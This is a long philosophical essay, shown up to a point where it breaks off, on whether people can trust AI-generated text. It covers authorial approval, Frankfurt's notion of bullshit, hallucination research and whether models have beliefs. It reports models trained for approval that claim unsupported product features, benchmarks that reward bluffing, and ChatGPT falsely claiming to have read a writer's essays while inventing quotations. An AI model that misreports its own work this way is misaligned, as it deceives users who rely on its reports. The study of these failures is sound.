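Most people who use models to write do read the result, so they know roughly what they are approving. Schwitzgebel argued in July 2026 that approving text is still a poor substitute for writing it. In a passage that Daily Nous quotes, he contrasts a colleague's effort to find the right words with "passive after-the-fact assent" to a model's. He argues that readers easily let an approximate word pass once a sentence is on the page, whereas a writer has to look for the right one. He adds that even experts do not know everything that influences their choice of words, so they may not notice that they would have put something differently.

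Suppose an editor approves the sentence "The ferry is reliable" in a model's draft. She would have written that the ferry is usually on time in summer, and if asked about January, she would have said that storms often delay it. Her approval is sincere, but the sentence is broader than what she believes, and readers planning a winter trip will assume she meant it.

Schwitzgebel's other argument is that an expert's authorship is itself evidence of a text's worth. This depends on his view that human experts think differently from and better than language models, and choose their words with more sensitivity to the subject. A commenter called Matt found that view a little self-satisfied and reported that newer models are rather good at grasping what a writer was struggling to say. If models keep improving, this argument will weaken, but the point about nodding will not, because it concerns the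 reader's attention. A better model might even make the problem worse, because the draft would give an editor fewer reasons to stop.

Schwitzgebel thinks journals should reject papers that language models wrote, though he says he is not calling for a blanket rejection of the models in writing. Much of the Daily Nous discussion was about this proposal. The philosopher Dale E. Miller agreed that human authorship is useful evidence of quality when he finds an unpublished paper online. But he thought publication in the journal *Ethics* is such strong evidence that it hardly matters whether the author is human. A commenter called Grumpy Logician answered that published papers vary a great deal, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any referee. Miller accepted this for authors whose work he respects, but he wasn't sure he should prefer a paper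 by an unknown human to one by an AI.

Eli Alshanetsky agreed with Schwitzgebel that an expert's word choice has value but objected to making it a condition of publication. Journals can enforce rules against plagiarism because they can trace copied text to its source. They have no comparable way to verify human authorship, so they would have to rely on pledges and on editors' hunches about style, which would favour authors the editors already trust.

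Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, would not be worth reading. Kris Rhodes replied that the relevant question was whether a computer's claim to have solved it would be worth reading, and thought the answer was still no. Braham had already given a real example. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had used a Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about polynomials, and other mathematicians had begun checking it. Rhodes added that mathematicians can check a proof formally, so the author's choice of words matters little, but that it matters a lot in philosophy. Braham thought philosophers can check some things too, such as whether Kant's formulations of his moral law are equivalent.

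Kenny Easwaran added a report from someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen appeared to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. The anecdote is second-hand, but it supports Schwitzgebel's distinction between a sound argument and a text that deserves attention. It also shows how little approval might mean at such speed, since nobody could vouch for 1,000 papers in a few weeks the way an author vouches for one.

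### "I stand by the content"

Approval might count for more if it came with an explicit promise. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda proposed one when LessWrong began to require authors to put text with substantial AI involvement in marked blocks. Nanda dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini model with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result until he is happy with it. He worried that readers would take a marked block as a sign of low quality, and suggested that authors could instead declare "I stand by the content of this piece" as firmly as if they had written it themselves. He added that he would cut anything the model wrote that he considered false testimony.

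A moderator had just explained why labelling posts with the degree of AI involvement would not be enough. Posts on the site often refer to the author's own experience, for instance by mentioning that something was surprising. The moderator thought that if a model wrote such a remark, editing usually can't turn it into testimony. Nanda's proposal partly addresses this concern, because authors normally know whether something surprised them and can delete the sentence if it didn't.

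The moderator answered that Nanda's promise was roughly the right standard, but that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether they meet it. Experienced members also made this mistake, though less often than new ones. Another commenter predicted that the problem would get worse as models became more persuasive. Nanda asked why a policy would matter if the site didn't trust its users, since it would need some other way to judge quality anyway.

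The two sides were close in practice. The site's detector gave the four posts Nanda had offered as examples a score of zero, and a moderator regarded tidying up dictation as quite different from having a model write. Nanda said he would be reasonably happy with a rule that covered "text written or dictated by a human", and the moderator agreed. One reply offered a useful test, in which the author imagines a reader asking "Why are you so confident?" about any sentence in the post. If the honest answer might be that the model put it more strongly than the author would have, the author doesn't yet stand by the content.

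Another participant's experience shows how someone could fail that test in good faith. He dictated a long series of posts, had Claude clean up the transcripts, and then edited them by hand. Two-thirds of the way through, he reported that the results seemed no worse than his normal writing and that he hadn't noticed Claude adding or leaving out points. He later reread the texts, found them basically useless and rewrote almost every sentence. He mostly blamed himself, because he had dictated too little detail and had read them as someone who already understood the ideas. The texts explained the ideas poorly, though he did not say they were false. Even so, he had sincerely approved writing that he would not endorse on a second reading.

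Promises are also easy to make in bad faith. Moderators of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked authors to disclose their use of AI, then saw low-effort generated posts that opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text (EA Forum, 2026). Such a statement gives readers a named person to hold to the promise, but a model can also write it, so readers must take it on trust.

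The software developer Simon Willison has a stricter rule for his blog. He writes any text that expresses opinions or uses the word "I" himself, regardless of how carefully he could check a draft (Willison, 2026). He uses models to proofread his posts, and will let one update the documentation for his code or write a README, the file that introduces a software project. He then removes sentences from the README such as "This is designed to help make code easier to maintain", because the model made up the reason.

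The example shows a kind of sentence that a publisher's approval can't fix. If a README states that a program runs on Windows, Willison can test the program and come to believe the sentence on good evidence. If it states that he designed the program to be easy to maintain, he may agree that the program is easy to maintain, but agreeing can't change what he intended when he designed it. The rule lets the model write the sentence about Windows, but someone still has to run the test.

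## The view that the text is produced without regard for truth

The language model that made up a reason for the design of Simon Willison's software probably wasn't lying. A liar has to believe that what they say is false, whereas the model supplied a reason that sounded plausible. Some philosophers think models produce all their text this way, including the true sentences. They call such text bullshit, a word that Harry Frankfurt made into a philosophical term in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986).

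### Liars and bullshitters

In one of Frankfurt's examples, Fania Pascal, who was unwell, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog. By her account, this disgusted Wittgenstein because she had no idea how a run-over dog feels. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurdly intolerant but thinks it points to a real fault, which is that Pascal was "not even trying" to describe her feeling accurately. She wasn't lying, since she did feel bad, and she hadn't made a careless mistake about dogs.

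Frankfurt calls the liar "inescapably concerned with truth-values". To mislead a passenger about the last ferry, a liar needs a view about when it leaves and must then give a different time. The bullshitter has some other purpose, such as impressing an audience, and picks out or invents whatever serves it. What he says may happen to be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which can be an exact copy and still be a fake because of how it was made.

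Bullshitters also hide something, which is that they don't care whether their statements are true. Friends in a "bull session" try out opinions to hear how they sound, and may not believe what they say either. Everyone present knows this, so Frankfurt does not count it as bullshit.

Frankfurt later accepted that a person can lie and bullshit at once, as when advertisers who don't care about the truth happen to know that their claims are false. In *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, Stokke and Fallis (2025) tentatively suggest a test that allows for this, on which a speaker is not guided by the truth if she would make a statement for the same reasons whether she believed or disbelieved it. Louise, who wants to sell Tom an umbrella, tells him that it always rains in Chicago at this time of year. She is lying because she believes the opposite, and she is also bullshitting because she would have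 said it to make the sale even if she had believed it. Jerry is only lying when he gets out of a dinner invitation by pretending that he is eating with his mother. If he really had been eating with her, he would have said so because it was true.

### Which part of the maxim a bullshitter breaks

In *Lying as a violation of Grice's first maxim of quality*, Fallis recalls his 2009 definition, under which people lie if they say what they believe to be false while believing that Grice's rule against doing so is in effect. A liar therefore violates the first submaxim of quality, but a bullshitter who is merely guessing does not.

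*Bullshit, trust, and evidence* (Briciu, 2021) argues that the bullshitter breaks the second submaxim, which forbids claims without adequate evidence. One of Briciu's examples is a man who tours the United States lecturing on a system for beating casinos, which he sincerely believes in but which is full of silly errors. He cares about the truth and isn't even indifferent to the evidence, so Frankfurt's definition doesn't cover him. Briciu calls him careless. Indifference is an attitude, whereas carelessness is a failure to take care of something one ought to, and people can be careless about things that matter to them.

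This account depends on who decides what evidence is adequate. Dynel, whose rival account Briciu discusses, leaves that to the speaker, so a speaker with low standards could easily satisfy the submaxim. Briciu thinks the standard depends on the subject and purpose of the conversation. A reliable newspaper is enough for someone describing a quarrel between political parties, but not for someone judging a scientific hypothesis. Briciu's reading fits the purpose of the maxim better, because a passenger asking about the ferry needs the right time, and a speaker's confidence in bad evidence doesn't help her get it.

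Some bullshitters obey even the second submaxim. Suppose Louise had studied the weather records and rightly believed that it always rained in Chicago at that time of year, but would have told Tom so whether or not it was true, to sell the umbrella. She would keep both submaxims, because she believed what she said and had good evidence for it. She would arguably still break Grice's general rule, "Try to make your contribution one that is true", because the truth of her remark would have nothing to do with why she made it.

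### The charge against ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) apply Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to language models. They count any utterance as bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is hard bullshit if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about his aims, and soft bullshit if he doesn't.

Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they reflect its design, which is to continue a text in a likely and human-sounding way. Likely sentences are often true, so the model will do better than chance, but so will a competent human bullshitter. They acknowledge that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and that nobody would call it a bullshitter. Unlike a rock, ChatGPT produces sentences that look like attempts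 to state facts.

Hicks and colleagues are less sure whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit, because that depends on whether a function can count as an intention. Developers refined ChatGPT to imitate human speech, in a process that Hicks and colleagues compare to artificial selection. If this function counts as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for an ordinary speaker and so misleads its audience about what it is doing.

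They also object to calling a model's false statements "hallucinations", because the word suggests that a system which normally perceives the world has malfunctioned. A model doesn't perceive anything, and it produces its false sentences by the same process as its true ones.

Hicks and colleagues wrote about early chatbots. Their evidence includes a lawyer's brief full of invented court decisions and a request for biology sources that produced five references, none of them real. They report that connecting ChatGPT to a mathematics program made it only moderately better at simple problems. In their view, a model with access to a database uses it only to make its text more convincing.

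This view is harder to maintain about the agents of 2026. Suppose the ferry agent, which takes its times from the company's timetable, also leaves out any time it can't find. Its sentences then depend on the facts in a way a bullshitter's do not. Hicks and colleagues could still say that the agent doesn't care about the facts. But if no behaviour could count as caring, they are really objecting that the agent has no mind, and Frankfurt's contrast between two kinds of speaker adds little to that objection.

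### Judging the text instead of the process

Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) gave three reasons for judging a model's outputs instead of the process behind them. One is that indifference to the truth may require a mind, because an indifferent person could have cared about the truth, and it is doubtful that a model could. Wyatt (2026) explains the other two in a talk, *Output first*. Models trained to be correct seem to track the truth, so they are not wholly indifferent to it, yet they still sometimes produce nonsense. And Hicks and colleagues' account implies that everything a model writes is bullshit, including its most useful answers.

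Gunkel and Coghlan did not work out an alternative in detail, but Wyatt does. He starts from Florian Cova's *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024), which points out that bullshit can track the truth. Wyatt gives the example of a visitor to a restaurant in Nice who points at a line on the menu and is told by the waiter that it is "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence". The dish turns out to be sardines in oil, which an experienced diner might have guessed, because whoever wrote the menu chose the name to fit the dish. For Cova, an assertion is bullshit if it appears to make an interesting contribution to an inquiry but a minimally competent person would find it much less interesting on closer inspection.

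On Wyatt's simpler account, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. ChatGPT's answer is bullshit in this sense when Wyatt asks for five recent articles on a theory of truth and it lists five that don't exist. Claude's review of a draft of Wyatt's isn't bullshit, because it finds real flaws in the argument.

Wyatt's definition classifies both cases sensibly, but it no longer measures what the maxim of quality is about. If a resident honestly gives a passenger a time from an outdated timetable, her answer is bullshit on this definition because it doesn't further the passenger's inquiry. A stranger's guess is not bullshit if it happens to be right.

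Wyatt separately defines bullshitting as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. But this definition also depends on results. A program that invented a third of its departure times and got the rest right would not be bullshitting, even though passengers would have good reason to complain about how it worked.

### What training for approval does

Whether a model's claims depend on its own estimate of the truth is partly a question for experiment. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a "bullshit index" to measure this. For each of many statements, they record two numbers. The first, *p*, is the probability that the model gives to the statement's being true when they question it separately in a multiple-choice format. The second, *y*, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. They then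 calculate the correlation between the two:

*r* = ((*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *m*₁ is the average estimate for statements the model labels true, *m*₀ is the average for those it labels false, *s* is the standard deviation of all the estimates, and *q* is the share of statements it labels true. The index is 1 − |*r*|, so it runs from 0, when claims follow estimates perfectly, to 1, when they are unrelated.

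Suppose three speakers each consider four statements, and privately give them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Speaker | Says of the four statements, in order | *r* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Lying | False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Indifferent | True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |

The honest speaker and the liar get the same low index, because the liar's claims depend just as closely on what he thinks is true. The sign of *r* distinguishes them. A speaker who is sincerely wrong about everything also gets a low index, because the index compares claims with the speaker's own estimates, not with the facts.

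The index doesn't show why a speaker's claims follow the estimates, so it would miss an umbrella seller who tells the truth only because it happens to be profitable. It is also undefined for a speaker who calls every statement true, because there are no statements called false to compare. Finally, treating the multiple-choice answers as the model's beliefs assumes that models have belief-like states and that this method finds them.

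Liang and colleagues tested how a model changes after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly. In their experiment, an AI shop assistant has information about the features of three products, while the customer sees only the prices. The customer wants a particular feature, and the researchers control whether the assistant's information lists that feature as present in the cheapest product, lists it as absent or doesn't mention it.

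After training, Llama-3-8b was much more likely to claim that a product had a feature when its information didn't support the claim. When the information didn't mention the feature, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the information listed the feature as absent, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. In Grice's terms, the first kind of answer lacks adequate evidence, and the second contradicts the evidence the model was given. The model's bullshit index rose by 0.285.

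In one case, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before training, an older model, Llama-2-7b, replied that the information didn't specify the panel type for two of the three sets. After training, it said that those two could offer "deeper blacks" and "more vibrant colors". Liang and colleagues found that training changed the models' estimates of the truth less than it changed their tendency to report them. The share of answers with the highest satisfaction rating also rose, to more than 80%.

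These results count against the idea that models are indifferent to truth by design. Before this training, Llama-3-8b usually reported what its information supported, so it was only partly indifferent, and the training made it more so. The results don't establish how much a 2026 model would change, because the two models were small even for their time and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction.

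Training on ratings can also make models more accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues cite studies in which it made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The effect presumably depends on what the raters can check, since they can't penalise a false claim if they have no way to tell that it's false.

### Why tests reward guessing

Even a developer who rewards only correct answers can end up with a model that makes things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

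The first stage of training, which fits a model to a large collection of text, is part of the explanation. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which fits the text well will make errors even if the text contains none. Their proof uses the model to judge a mixture of valid statements and an equal number of random errors, accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model writes errors must be at least twice the rate at which it misjudges these statements, minus two corrections that are small in typical cases.

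Models can judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose two models know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions and have a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If the first admits ignorance on the other 30, it scores 70. If the second guesses, it gets six more right on average, so it scores 76 but also makes 24 false statements. If the tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score only 52. Kalai and colleagues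 therefore want to change the scoring of the main tests rather than just add a few tests for hallucination, which would leave the incentive to guess in place.

Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, for example "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". The usual test scoring would give B no points for the vague answer in Grice's South of France example, but might give a point for "Cannes".

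Frankfurt thought that people inevitably bullshit when circumstances require them to talk about things they don't know, according to the Australian magazine Inside Story. A test that gives no credit for "I don't know" creates such circumstances. But a model that guesses to score well does best by choosing the answer most likely to be true, as a student does in an exam, so it is not indifferent to the truth in the way that Louise is. The shop assistant was rewarded for pleasing the customer, which a false answer could do as easily as a true one. The model's fault is presenting a guess as knowledge, which breaks the second submaxim.

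Some research on hallucination measures faithfulness to documents rather than truth. *Innovation* (2026) builds on an earlier theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is any statement in the body of documents from which the training text comes. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. If Wikipedia still gave the old ferry time, a model would be hallucinating if it gave the new time but not if it repeated the old one. Results about this kind of hallucination therefore can't establish whether a model is indifferent to the truth.

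### The person who publishes without checking

Hicks and colleagues also consider whether the real bullshitter is the person using the model. A student who submits a generated essay wants it to look like the work of someone who understands the subject, and may not care whether its claims are true. The student undoubtedly has a mind and could have cared. Frankfurt's essay already allows for borrowed words, since he says Pascal might have picked up her phrase from someone else and repeated it "quite mindlessly".

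A website owner who publishes generated pages to attract advertising, without reading them, fits this description well. If one page says that the last ferry leaves at nine, she would have published it for the same reason even if she believed that the ferry left at eight, because she never read the page. So she fails the test that Stokke and Fallis propose. If she also puts an invented reporter's name on the page, she hides what she is up to, as Frankfurt's bullshitter does. This holds even if the model checked the timetable carefully and the page is correct.

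Someone can publish text without reading it and still care whether it is true. A site owner cares if she pays someone to check a sample of her pages and would shut the site down if many were wrong. Whether she has been careless depends on how accurate the sample was and on what readers will use the pages for. An error rate of 2% might be tolerable in a list of films to watch, but not in a table of medicine doses.

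An editor who skims a generated page and approves it is more like the man with the casino system, since he wants the page to be right and believes it is. He has adequate evidence by Dynel's standard if he thinks a quick look is enough, but not by Briciu's, because a passenger planning to catch the last ferry needs a time that someone or something has checked against the timetable.

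## The view that readers should treat the text as an instrument or a fiction

A clock has no beliefs, but people can reasonably rely on it to learn the time. Perhaps they should read generated text in the same way, without looking for a speaker, and consider only how often sentences from that source turn out to be true.

There is a good case for treating the text as an instrument. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, quote the columnist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two days when the usual ones were closed. GPT-5 gave him almost a dozen options, all of them real, and he enrolled his children in one. He didn't have to decide whether GPT-5 believed anything. Sincere speakers can also be wrong. If a sincere neighbour is right about the ferries nine times out of ten and a program is right 99 times out of 100, a passenger should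 consult the program.

### Informants and clocks

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguishes informants, who tell you things, from sources of information, such as clocks or tree stumps, that you can infer things from.

Miranda Fricker's *Group Testimony?* explains how Craig arrives at the idea of a good informant. He imagines people in a simple society who need true beliefs to survive, can't gather enough alone, and so must work out whom to ask. A good informant is likely to be right, willing to answer honestly, and shows signs of being both. For example, someone up a tree who can see for miles is a good person to ask about approaching predators.

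People can also be sources of information. If a man comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, his housemate can tell that the afternoon was sunny. His words can be a source in the same way. He might tell a companion at the door that he forgot his sun cream, while the housemate overhears from upstairs. Miranda Fricker counts him as an informant for the companion but only as a source of information for the housemate, whom he wasn't addressing. So a reader can learn from a sentence without being told anything, as the instrument view requires.

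Craig holds that someone who lacks the relevant belief is at most a source of information. A text with no believing speaker is therefore at most a source of information too, like a clock. The same apparently applies to Stella, the creationist who teaches evolution. That seems harsh, because she understands the evidence and can answer her pupils' questions.

The two kinds of source can let people down in different ways. Miranda Fricker borrows an example from the philosopher Annette Baier, in which Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If he sleeps in one day, they may be annoyed, but he hasn't betrayed them. But if a neighbour asked him the time and he read it off a watch he knew to be unreliable, without warning her, he would betray her trust that he would answer responsibly.

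The warning matters because it saves the neighbour from having to know about the watch. A stopped clock gives no warning and goes on showing a time. Anyone who relies on an instrument therefore has to know some things about it already:

1. what it is and what it measures;
2. how to read it, for instance whether someone has put the clock forward for summer;
3. how accurate it is on this kind of question, and when it tends to fail.

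Philosophers disagree about how much a hearer must know about a speaker's reliability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists among the field's main questions whether hearers need beliefs about that reliability, or evidence for such beliefs. Miranda Fricker requires some background reason to think the speaker competent and sincere. Even then, the hearer can rely partly on the speaker. A visitor who asks a stranger for directions doesn't need to know which streets he knows, because she can presume that he will say so if he doesn't know the way. She is presuming that he follows the maxim of quality, which nobody can presume of an instrument such as a clock.

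### Whether the sentences mean anything

Readers can use generated text as an instrument only if they can understand its sentences, just as people can use a clock only if they can read its face. Some philosophers deny that these sentences have any meaning to understand.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if a speaker's intentions give them one, and that language models lack the necessary intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal.

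They extend the argument to words that seem unambiguous. Any string of letters could mean endlessly many things across possible languages, so something has to connect it to one language. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but footwear in Canadian English. Like Grice's theory of meaning, this account depends on what the speaker intends, but the intention needn't be conscious. It is enough that a thought about the animal leads Sita to say "bat".

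Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even these modest intentions. A model converts text into numbers that stand for fragments of words, and it learns which fragments tend to follow which. They add that it encodes "bat" the same way whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment, but that is true only of the first step. Stone and Stojnić explain that a model then adjusts its representation of each word to fit the surrounding text, so "racket" ends up with different numbers near "tennis" than near "din". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the model is still tracking patterns among words and has no thoughts about tennis.

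Stone and Stojnić reject the other premise, that meaning requires intention, citing human mistakes as evidence. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but accidentally says "Rats belong to the family felidae." The sentence is still meaningful but false, and the contestant loses the point. Or suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". A nurse who tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

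Stone and Stojnić hold that a word gets its meaning from its history in a community and from the rules of the language. A person or a model produces the word by selecting it from a store of words acquired from other users. Neither has to intend the meaning, just as a chess program makes real moves without intending to follow the rules of chess. The account can also explain Sita's mistake, since her mind selected the word for the animal and not the one that sounds the same. Such slips are harder for Hattiangadi and Schoubye to explain, so Stone and Stojnić seem to have the stronger argument on this point.

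Sentences that depend on context are more difficult. Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules settle even what a pronoun refers to. Their example is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers could easily guess that "her" means Thatcher, but they tend to hear a mistake about Reagan's sex, as though a rule required that reading. It is less clear that a rule could settle which harbour "The last ferry leaves at nine" refers to if the page has mentioned two. A reader could ask a human author which one they meant.

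Much of this dispute does not apply to older programs that turn weather data into written forecasts. Engineers decide which data each phrase should express, so the sentences can take their meaning from the engineers' intentions. Nobody makes such decisions for a chatbot's individual sentences.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from generated text. If a reader asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it produces a sentence about bats, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because the other meaning would be useless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning", and say that readers supply it by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the sentence.

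Stone and Stojnić, by contrast, say that meaning requires little, but they leave open whether a chatbot means or asserts anything. If they are right, a page that gives the wrong departure time is false, and readers can criticise it as such, though perhaps nobody said it.

### Learning from make-believe

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), the philosopher Fintan Mallory accepts that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, but argues that it has a meaning within a game of make-believe that its users play.

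Mallory relies on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object whose real features determine what participants should imagine. If the actor playing Brutus stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience should imagine a stabbing with a dagger, whatever the banana's grower intended. Text can be a prop too. Walton describes cracks in a rock that happen to spell the beginning of a story about three bears. People could read and enjoy the story knowing that it had no author.

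Most make-believe is for the sake of the story, but people can also use it to learn about real things. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns roughly where Crotone is by imagining Italy as a boot, without having to believe that it is one.

Mallory thinks people usually approach chatbots this way. His main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory points out that if she had believed the program was a person, she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He compares her to a theatregoer who cries at a character's death. Mallory admits that he wasn't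 there, but his theory doesn't depend on being right about her.

Mallory uses the pocket calculator to explain how a pretend conversation can produce knowledge. A person who types "1 + 1" treats the mark on the screen as the answer to a question, though the calculator doesn't know the number system, just as a chatbot doesn't know English. Someone who turns the calculator upside down to spell words is playing a different game with the same marks. The first game is informative because the calculator's outputs reliably match the results of correct arithmetic. A Ouija board also supports a pretend conversation, but its messages don't reliably match anything, so the players learn nothing about the world from them.

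Make-believe explains how people can interpret the output, but whether they should believe it depends on how reliable it is. The same distinction applies when they pass the information on. On Mallory's view, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, because Siri doesn't say anything. A listener who wants to know about the film ignores the pretence and just takes in the time it starts.

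Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's theory makes chatbots too much like calculators. Mallory treats a chatbot as a more convincing prop, while they think it is actually closer to being a real speaker. They compare the make-believe to treating a cardboard box as a fire engine, which doesn't require the box to be able to fight fires. One might add that if the box had a pump and a hose and could put out small fires, "pretend fire engine" would no longer describe it adequately. A chatbot that can look up a timetable, explain where a departure time came from and correct a mistake is arguably more like the box with the hose. Mallory applies his theory only to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, and accepts that later systems might need a different one.

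Williams and Bayne's other objection is to Mallory's comparison with science. He suggests that pretending a chatbot is a speaker can reveal something about its internal workings, much as scientists learn from models that he also regards as make-believe. They reply that if all scientific models are fictions in this sense, the contrast between a fictional speaker and a literal one largely disappears.

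A passenger who wants to know when the ferry leaves can find out from a calculator-like prop or from a partial speaker, so neither objection would worry her. Her problem is that a web page may give her no reason to start pretending.

### The page that doesn't look like an instrument

People can't knowingly treat something as a prop if they think it is the real thing. Mallory accepts that someone who argues with a Twitter bot, believing it is a person, is mistaken rather than playing a game. A reader who thinks a local journalist wrote a machine-generated guide is in the same position.

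It is unclear whether her mistake prevents her from learning. Mallory imagines a viewer who mistakes the film *Fargo* for a true story and comes to believe, correctly, that Fargo is in North Dakota. He says it isn't obvious whether the viewer knows this. Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave open a similar question about people who mistake a model's output for assertions. Suppose a reader believes the ferry time because she thinks a journalist checked it, when a reliable program did. Her belief is true and comes from a good source, but her reason for holding it is false. If the owner replaces the program with a worse one, that reason will seem just as good to her.

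The harbour clock meets all the requirements for relying on an instrument. It is obviously a clock, passengers know how to read it, and they can compare it with their phones. They can also find out who made it and whether it has been running slow. An unlabelled page may meet none of these requirements. The reader doesn't know that a model wrote it. She can't see the prompt, so she doesn't know whether the owner asked for a factual guide or an advertisement. She also doesn't know which model the owner used or whether it had the timetable, so she can't look up how accurate the model is on such questions.

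Suppose half the ferry guides on the web come from a program that is right 98% of the time, and half from one that is right 60% of the time. If readers could tell them apart, they could rely on the first program's guides and check the second's. If they can't, and have nothing else to go on, they can only give each guide a 79% chance of being right, so the better program's accuracy hardly helps them.

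A defender of the instrument view can reply that the website itself is the instrument. Regular visitors may rely on its departure times because they have found them usually right, without knowing how the site works. This is reasonable for ferries, since anyone who goes to the harbour finds out whether the page was correct. It is less reasonable for advice about pensions or medicines, where readers may discover an error only years later, if at all. First-time visitors have no experience of the site to rely on, and a good record with ferries doesn't show that it is accurate about anything else.

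Generated text can also mislead readers about its own reliability. Stone and Stojnić discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was reading them, it replied that it was reading "every word" and quoted lines that weren't in her work. It had not retrieved the essays. Guinzburg at least knew that she was using a chatbot and could compare its quotations with what she had written. A page with an invented reporter's name also misrepresents where its claims come from, and most of its readers can't make such a comparison.

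### A proof that a computer has checked

Readers of a machine-checked mathematical proof need neither a sincere author nor a record of past accuracy. The proof is written in a formal language, and a program checks whether every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. The program accepts or rejects the proof in the same way whether the author was an honest mathematician, a fraud or a model that tried thousands of steps at random.

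Readers therefore don't need to know which model wrote the proof, what prompt it received or how often its other proofs fail. They have to rely on the checking program, but that is an instrument much like the clock, with known makers and reproducible results. They also need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. A model could prove something trivial and describe it in English as the solution to a famous problem. The proof would pass the check, but the description would still be unsupported.

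No checker can do the same for "The last ferry leaves at nine", because its truth depends on what the ferry company has decided and can't be worked out from the rest of the page. The publisher could link the sentence to the company's timetable, but a passenger who follows the link no longer needs the page.

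## Whether language models have beliefs that their sentences could express

A passenger who can't check the ferry time on a generated page might still rely on the sincerity of the language model that wrote it, if the model has beliefs and wrote what it believed. This report has so far assumed, for the sake of argument, that the ferry agent has beliefs. Researchers have begun to test whether real models have beliefs or anything like them.

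### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state of a model to count as belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** The state mostly marks true claims as true and false claims as false.
- **Coherence.** It fits with the model's other states. A model that marks "The last ferry leaves at eight" as true should mark "The last ferry leaves at nine" as false.
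- **Uniformity.** It marks truth in the same way whether the subject is ferries or chemistry.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in working out what to write.

A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Sincerity also requires that the state can differ from what the model writes. If a model's belief were simply whatever it wrote, every model would be sincere by definition.

Sceptics often object that a model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and they came to track the truth, at least about some things, because it helped them do that. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text. The reply shows only that models could have beliefs.

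In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein thought that a model's behaviour would provide little evidence about whether it has beliefs. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not want them. Other philosophers think that behaviour is enough. On their view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational.

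Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on that idea. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, they used 16 separate prompts to ask for a probability, ask for a decision, or offer a bet at stated odds.

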